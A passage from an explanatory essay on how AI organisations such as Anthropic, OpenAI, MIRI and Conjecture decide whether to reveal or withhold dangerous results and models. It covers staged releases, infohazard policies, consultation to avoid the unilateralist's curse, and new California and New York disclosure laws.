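Alexander then shows that company leaders held these views before they had anything to sell. Amodei was discussing the danger from superintelligence in 2013, when he didn't work in technology. In a 2017 interview he asked how AI organisations could keep cooperating as others joined in "once they see how powerful AI is". Finally, Alexander argues that such a plot would be an incredibly stupid way to make money. That argument gained some support in September, when AI shares fell after the calls for a slowdown and Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's sale of shares to the public.

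This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but a sincere warning can still help sell a product. An investor who hears that Mythos can find flaws in every major operating system learns the same thing whatever Anthropic's motives were. Shares in five security companies fell 5% to 11% after that announcement, so investors treated it as commercial news.

Sincerity also doesn't settle who should be in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but he opposes letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was ahead in that competition and preparing to sell shares. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, noted that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. How companies respond to a specific bill is better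 evidence of their sincerity than the essays they publish.

### False alarms

Warnings become less useful if too many of them are about harmless models. Suppose that one new model in ten is dangerous, and that a company issues a warning for 90% of the dangerous models and 20% of the harmless ones. An official who hears a warning should put the chance of danger at about 33%. If the company warns about 80% of its harmless models too, that figure drops to 11%, barely above the 10% the official would have assumed without a warning.

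OpenAI at first withheld the full GPT-2 model as a precaution because it was unsure of the risks, then released it later in 2019. Much stronger language models followed without the disaster that critics of the decision remember OpenAI predicting, and GPT-2 became the usual example of a false alarm. A precaution taken under uncertainty can be reasonable even when nothing goes wrong, but people who remember only the outcome may assume that the next company to withhold a model is exaggerating too.

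An alarm can also cause governments to act on the wrong thing. If Anthropic was right about the Amazon report, officials shut down a product used by hundreds of millions of people because of an ability that was already widely available. A critic of Byrnes feared more generally that if people can gain political power by warning of a risk without showing evidence, others will do the same with risks that aren't real. Demonstrations help because they give outsiders evidence they can check.

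A warning that becomes a partisan issue may also lose half its audience. *AI scares and changing public beliefs* gives the example of climate change, where about half of the American public became more sceptical as the scientific evidence grew stronger. The essay recommends modesty about uncertain claims and respect for the listener, but its author admits having no tested method of persuasion.

To make its April warning credible, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes for many of the flaws it couldn't safely describe. A hash is a short code calculated from the full description of a flaw. Nobody can work out the flaw from the code, and in practice nobody can write a different description that gives the same code. Once developers have fixed a flaw, Anthropic can publish the description, and anyone can confirm that the company had it in April by checking that it gives the same code. Until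 then, outsiders have to take most of the warning on trust. When Anthropic announced Mythos, developers had fixed less than 1% of the flaws it had found.

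## Rules for when to hold back

Anthropic could use hashes for its list of software flaws, but most decisions about what to reveal are harder. Since 2018, several organisations have written rules for making them. Some are meant to avoid speeding up AI progress and others to prevent misuse, such as spam and propaganda, so a rule can achieve one aim without helping with the other.

### MIRI's private research

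When MIRI decided in 2018 to keep most of its results private, it was worried about what theoretical work might make possible. Nate Soares explained the difficulty by comparing interval arithmetic with probability theory. In interval arithmetic, a computer stores a lower and an upper limit for each number, so engineers know how large a rounding error can be, but nobody can use this technique to make computers faster. Researchers relied on probability theory when they invented machine learning, even though a programmer can run an image classifier without thinking much about probability.

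A new theory of safe AI might resemble either one, and Soares thought it was very hard to predict what others would build on an idea five or ten years later. MIRI therefore kept its research private by default.

The institute expected the policy to make new researchers harder to recruit and assess, bring in fewer comments from outsiders, give donors less to judge it by, and make it less helpful to others working on the same problems. It still expected its research to go faster overall, because its staff thought more freely in private. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, thought the policy was useful if only because it "generates data for the community", according to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018).

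The data were hard to interpret. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported that the private project Soares had been most excited about, an attempt to find a basis for AI other than the usual way of training neural networks, had "largely failed". Soares didn't know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the theory itself, and he didn't mention secrecy as a cause. More outside critics might have found a flaw sooner, but outsiders can't check that without seeing the work. If the ideas were wrong, hiding them probably saved little time for safety work.

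In 2023 the institute turned to persuading governments and the public. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* explains that politicians had become more willing to discuss extinction after events such as the release of ChatGPT, and that technical research now looked unlikely to succeed in time. The same models had made some of its staff more pessimistic about how long the world had left. MIRI's new strategy depended partly on public attention from the kind of launch its leaders had wanted companies to avoid.

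### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI's best-known rule had a different purpose, which was to guard against misuse. *Better language models and their implications* announced GPT-2 in February 2019, but OpenAI withheld the full model and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". It released the model in four sizes over nine months, from 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training) to about 1.5 billion. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the experiment, says the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to analyse the risks and benefits of each larger model.

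The gaps between GPT-2 releases produced some evidence. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing out of 10. The two middle sizes scored 6.07 and 6.72, and the largest scored 6.91. The last doubling in size had added only 0.19 points, which made OpenAI more willing to release the largest model. Another team found that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* concluded in November that there was no strong evidence of misuse so far, although the company admitted that it couldn't know about every threat.

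The plan also depended on other people's restraint. Several researchers, including students, copied GPT-2 in whole or in part. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, described how the independent researcher Connor Leahy announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI, then changed his mind after talking to the company and other researchers. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* cited two other groups that had held back their own large models. But other organisations released models bigger than GPT-2 that autumn, and OpenAI kept to its schedule mainly to give the field one complete example of a staged release.

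A later attempt went worse. Stability AI, which made the image generator Stable Diffusion, at first let people use the model only through its own servers, but somebody leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 gave people a few months to prepare for machine-written spam but did almost nothing to slow AI progress. OpenAI had published a paper on the model and samples of its writing on the first day, so rivals knew what a larger language model could do. Withholding the model also attracted more attention to it. Many machine-learning researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. Oren Etzioni, who ran a research institute that had staged a release of its own, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". *The Deferral Trap*, a University of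 Maryland paper, points out that Anthropic also publicised a model it was withholding when it published a 244-page report in 2026 on Mythos, which it had no plans to release.

### Conjecture's three levels

Leahy later became the head of Conjecture, whose *Internal Infohazard Policy*, published in July 2022, did aim to avoid speeding up AI. The policy classes every project as secret, private or public. Only people on a written list may know about a secret project. Staff may discuss a private project with certain groups, such as another safety organisation, and a public one with anybody. Any new project that could conceivably make AI more capable starts as secret. Leahy, as coordinator, knew about every project, and anyone who leaked deliberately, including senior managers, would lose their job.

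Conjecture's policy covers published techniques as well as new inventions. Staff must not reveal that the company uses, or is even interested in, a published technique for training networks faster, because the news would draw attention to the technique. Bostrom calls this kind of risk an attention hazard.

Conjecture limited each secret to a few people because each additional person who knows a secret makes a leak more likely. If each of 30 employees has a 99% chance of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that all of them do is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. If each has a 95% chance, it falls to 21%. At a large AI company with 1,000 employees, the chance that nobody talks is only 37%, even if each employee is 99.9% reliable.

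Conjecture can make a private project public only if everyone working on it agrees and a strong majority of trusted outsiders is persuaded. It was considering Yudkowsky and Christiano, among others, as the outsiders. Those two disagree about how much to share, so approval from both would mean more than approval from two people who think alike.

A reader complained that Conjecture's policy was mostly about procedure. The policy gives five examples of hazardous information and otherwise leaves project leaders and the coordinator to decide what is dangerous. Conjecture described the policy as imperfect and planned to review it every three months. Outsiders can't easily judge how well it worked, because they can't see the secrets that were kept. In the policy, Conjecture also acknowledges a serious drawback, which is that 99% of ideas are "brain food" and are valuable only if people share them.

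### Anthropic holds Claude back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. The company explained why in *Core views on AI safety* (8 March 2023). It thought safety researchers needed very capable models, because some dangers and safety methods appear only in large ones. But it didn't want its safety work to hasten the release of dangerous technology, so it generally didn't publish research on making models more capable, and it aimed to be "thoughtful about demonstrations of frontier capabilities (even without publication)". By then it had begun to offer Claude to customers, because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

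Holding Claude back probably saved some time for safety work, but ChatGPT's release limited how much. Suppose Anthropic had launched Claude at the start of August 2022 and set off the rush that ChatGPT set off four months later. If that rush made the whole field move 10% faster (an illustrative figure), four extra months of it would have added about 12 days' worth of progress.

The saving would be smaller still if rivals knew about Claude anyway. One reader of Anthropic's essay believed that OpenAI had heard about the model, and guessed, with about 30% confidence, that this was a substantial reason why OpenAI built ChatGPT. Another reader still thought Anthropic deserved credit. This reader ranked five options by how much they speed up AI, from least to most: building nothing, building a model in complete secrecy, building one that competitors hear about, promoting it with demonstrations,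 and both promoting it and releasing it to customers.

*Decoding Intentions*, a paper that CSET published in October 2023, also praised Anthropic for holding back. The paper is about costly signals, which are statements or actions that are believable because the sender would lose something by breaking a promise or failing to carry out a threat. A company that delays a finished product gives up customers and publicity while it waits, so the delay is more believable than a mere claim to care about safety. The paper argued that by waiting until another company had released something similar, Anthropic had shown that it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to cause.

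A favourable remark in the paper about a competitor's release date became part of a struggle for control of OpenAI. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the paper, was on OpenAI's board. Sam Altman told her that the paper had harmed the company, and she told the board that she wished she had phrased parts of it better. The board dismissed Altman that November, and he returned within days. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* repeats a *New Yorker* report, from a source familiar with the events, that Altman had played board members against one another to force Toner out.

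### The dispute over Claude 3

People questioned Anthropic's own restraint in March 2024, when it released Claude 3 and said that the largest version outperformed its competitors. Some who followed the company closely believed it had promised not to do this. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, had left a conversation with Amodei thinking that Anthropic was committed to not advancing the frontier. The writer Gwern Branwen had a similar impression after speaking to Amodei in October 2022. He thought Anthropic would train models at least as good as anyone's but release only second-best ones and let somebody else move first.

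Nobody produced a public statement in which Anthropic explicitly promised not to advance the state of the art. Amodei had said in an interview that the company shouldn't race ahead or try to build up excitement about the latest advances, but he had also spoken of staying reasonably close to the frontier. One employee said he had looked into the company's strategy before joining and never took it as such a promise. In September 2023 Anthropic had also adopted a policy that tied the development of stronger models to its safety measures rather than to what competitors had released.

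The critics answered that if the strategy had changed, Anthropic should have said so, since investors and employees may have supported the company because of an impression it didn't correct. They also cited a leaked investor document that predicted the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Branwen saw no necessary contradiction, because a company can build a large private lead without releasing its best model.

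People also disagreed about whether Claude 3 had advanced the frontier. It did clearly better than GPT-4 on one difficult science test, but the two were close on many others, and GPT-4 was already a year old. OpenAI might also have had a better model in private. A promise to stay behind the frontier is hard to check unless it specifies which tests count, whether it covers training or only release, and whether the comparison includes rivals' private models. Anthropic did show restraint in 2022, but it had not written down a rule that outsiders could hold it to.

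Two years later, Anthropic was no longer trying to wait for others. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* described Claude Fable 5 as significantly more capable than previous releases. It also discussed Anthropic's call for an industry-wide "option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development".

### Asking others first

Conjecture's requirement to consult outsiders is a remedy for the unilateralist's curse. Suppose five people could each publish a harmful result, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly thinking it would do good. If they decide separately, there is a 67% chance that somebody publishes. If they agree to follow a majority vote, the result is published only if at least three of them are wrong, and the chance falls to about 6%.

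They could also give everyone a veto, which would reduce the chance of a harmful publication to 0.03%. But a veto works badly when publishing would do good. If each person again has a 20% chance of being wrong, there is a 67% chance that at least one will object and block a useful warning. A majority vote would block it only 6% of the time.

These figures assume that people make mistakes independently. Five colleagues who have read the same essays and want the same company to succeed may all be wrong together, and then voting achieves little. In the extreme case, where they always make the same mistake, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, as often as one person. It is better to ask somebody who is likely to disagree.

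Asking advisers also spreads the information. If each adviser has a 99% chance of keeping a secret, the figure Conjecture uses, the secret has a 95% chance of staying safe with five advisers but only a 62% chance with 47. Someone with a sensitive result can outline it first and reveal the details only to people who need them to make a judgement.

In 2023 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy tried the remedy on a larger scale. She wanted to fund better measurements of what systems built from language models can do in the real world. She expected this to shorten timelines, but thought it would do more good by persuading people that powerful AI was close, if it was, and by making it possible to tie precautions to what models can do. To check whether she was subject to the curse, she wrote to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full time on reducing extreme risks from AI for several years,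 and asked them to reply by 8 September.

Thirty of the 47 people she asked replied. The main question was whether the funding programme would be positive or negative, ignoring other uses of the resources. Twenty-five chose "Positive" or "Lean positive", one chose "Lean negative", none chose "Negative" and four chose "No idea". Even if all 17 people who didn't reply had been opposed, supporters would still have been a slight majority. But many found the decision difficult. Only 16 of the 30 had a favourable first instinct, and 11 felt torn.

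Soares was one of the four who had no idea. He agreed that people need to see what AI can do, but feared that tests would give them false confidence. He also thought nobody had a workable plan for when the tests revealed a danger. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, leaned towards yes, depending on scale. He thought adapting existing models for less than about $1 million was probably fine, but that a $5 million project to train advanced models on a large variety of games would be bad.

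A commenter objected that someone independent should have run the survey. Cotra had chosen whom to ask, she influenced funding in their field, and the replies weren't anonymous. She tried to include several schools of thought, and she excluded ARC Evals from the grants because she was married to Christiano. Her respondents could still share blind spots. The survey is good evidence that few informed colleagues objected to this programme, but much weaker evidence that it did more good than harm.

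### What the law requires companies to reveal

Until recently, an AI company that didn't want to reveal a danger could usually stay silent. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the trade publication The Paypers, it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

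Both laws require companies to disclose dangers, but neither requires them to publish impressive results or explain how they trained a model. Some of these disclosures go only to officials. In California, incident reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public-records requests, so the government can learn about an incident without telling competitors what the model can do. This partly addresses the concerns of people who fear both secrecy and publicity.

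Unreleased models are harder to regulate. California requires a company to publish a report on a new model when it releases the model, so the company can avoid publishing one by keeping the model in-house. Its framework must still cover the dangers of internal use, and it must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment it makes of those dangers.

California's SB 53 requires fairly little and still took a long time to pass. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* pointed out that ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and the law didn't pass until September 2025. The article asked why anyone should expect stricter rules to come faster, when Amodei himself thought powerful AI was only a year or two away.

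### Withholding a model that is already at work

On 24 November 2026, Mills reported that some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI considered their companies' unreleased models too unsafe for the public. Withholding those models would protect the public from misuse, but it would save very little time for safety work if the companies' own researchers kept using them.

Suppose the leading company needs 12 months of ordinary work to build a dangerous successor, and a rival needs 15. The leader then finishes a new model that makes research 1.5 times as fast. If it uses the model only internally, it finishes the successor in 8 months. If it also sells the model and the rival's researchers use it, the rival finishes in 10 months, but the first dangerous system still arrives after 8. The leader could delay that system by four months only by not using the model for its own AI research.

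A release can matter in other ways, because it brings in money and because a rival two months behind puts more pressure on the leader to neglect safety than a rival seven months behind. But in this example, the date of the first dangerous system depends on the leader's internal work, which the public can't see.

AI models did much less to speed up research in 2022, when Anthropic held Claude back. *Core views on AI safety* already mentioned models that helped researchers write code, but that help was modest compared with the doubling of speed that METR found at Anthropic in October 2026. Delaying a release made some sense when a finished model could speed up the field mainly through publicity. It makes less sense when the model is doing the research, so Amodei's proposed waiting period on internal use would address the danger more directly than a later launch.

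### Five questions

These organisations disagree about a lot, but their rules have much in common. Under them, the decision to hold back a result depends on whether it is new, whether it reveals a method, who will learn most from it, whether it would soon appear anyway, and whether informed colleagues object.

The answers can conflict. For example, a surprising result helps rivals most, but it also gives a government the most reason to act. The question about timing is often the most useful, because publishing does little harm if the same result would have appeared within weeks. A short delay to get advice is usually worthwhile unless the danger is urgent, because people can always publish later but can't withdraw something that others have copied.

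In the earlier example, a researcher's agent, built on a public model, did a job her team hadn't expected AI to manage for years. Her way of using the model may be new, but thousands of people have the same tools, so somebody else will probably show something similar within weeks. If she has an ordinary audience, her video will use up at most minutes of the time left for safety work, and she can reasonably post it after asking two or three colleagues, including one who worries about acceleration. She should say how often the agent failed, leave out any new trick that made it work, and follow Karnofsky's advice to explain why haste is dangerous. If she has a million followers, many of them investors, the decision is less clear, and she might do better to write to the developer first.

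An evaluator usually has more to reveal and a better reason to reveal it. Suppose a testing organisation finds that a public model can break into company networks without help. Attackers can already use the model, and the people who run those networks may learn the most from the result. The organisation should warn the developer and the government at once, give defenders a short time to prepare, and then publish the score and how reliable it is. It can hold back the working attacks and the design of its agent for longer, much as ARC Evals withheld its transcripts in 2023. Most of the people Cotra surveyed supported measuring capabilities, but Habryka's condition applies here too, because an evaluator that has to build a much better agent to run the test has started to do capability research.

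If the model is unreleased, the same test result also shows other developers that the capability is possible. This gives the evaluator a stronger reason to start with private briefings, and to publish when the model comes out or a rival shows something similar. The evaluator should agree on a latest publication date in advance. Otherwise the developer can delay an embarrassing result for as long as it keeps the model in-house.

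A company with an unreleased model has the hardest decision, because it has to choose separately whether to sell the model, announce it and use it for research. The ability is new, competitors will learn a great deal from an announcement, and if the company is several months ahead, they might not have matched it soon otherwise. This favours a quiet launch or a delay, as the forecasters who advised OpenAI on GPT-4 also recommended. But thousands of employees can't keep a secret for long, and the company's managers have money at stake, so they are poor judges of what to do. They should give officials and independent evaluators the evidence whatever they decide to tell the public, and let people who don't profit from the model take part in the decision. If they want to leave more time for safety work, they also have to limit how their own researchers use the model.
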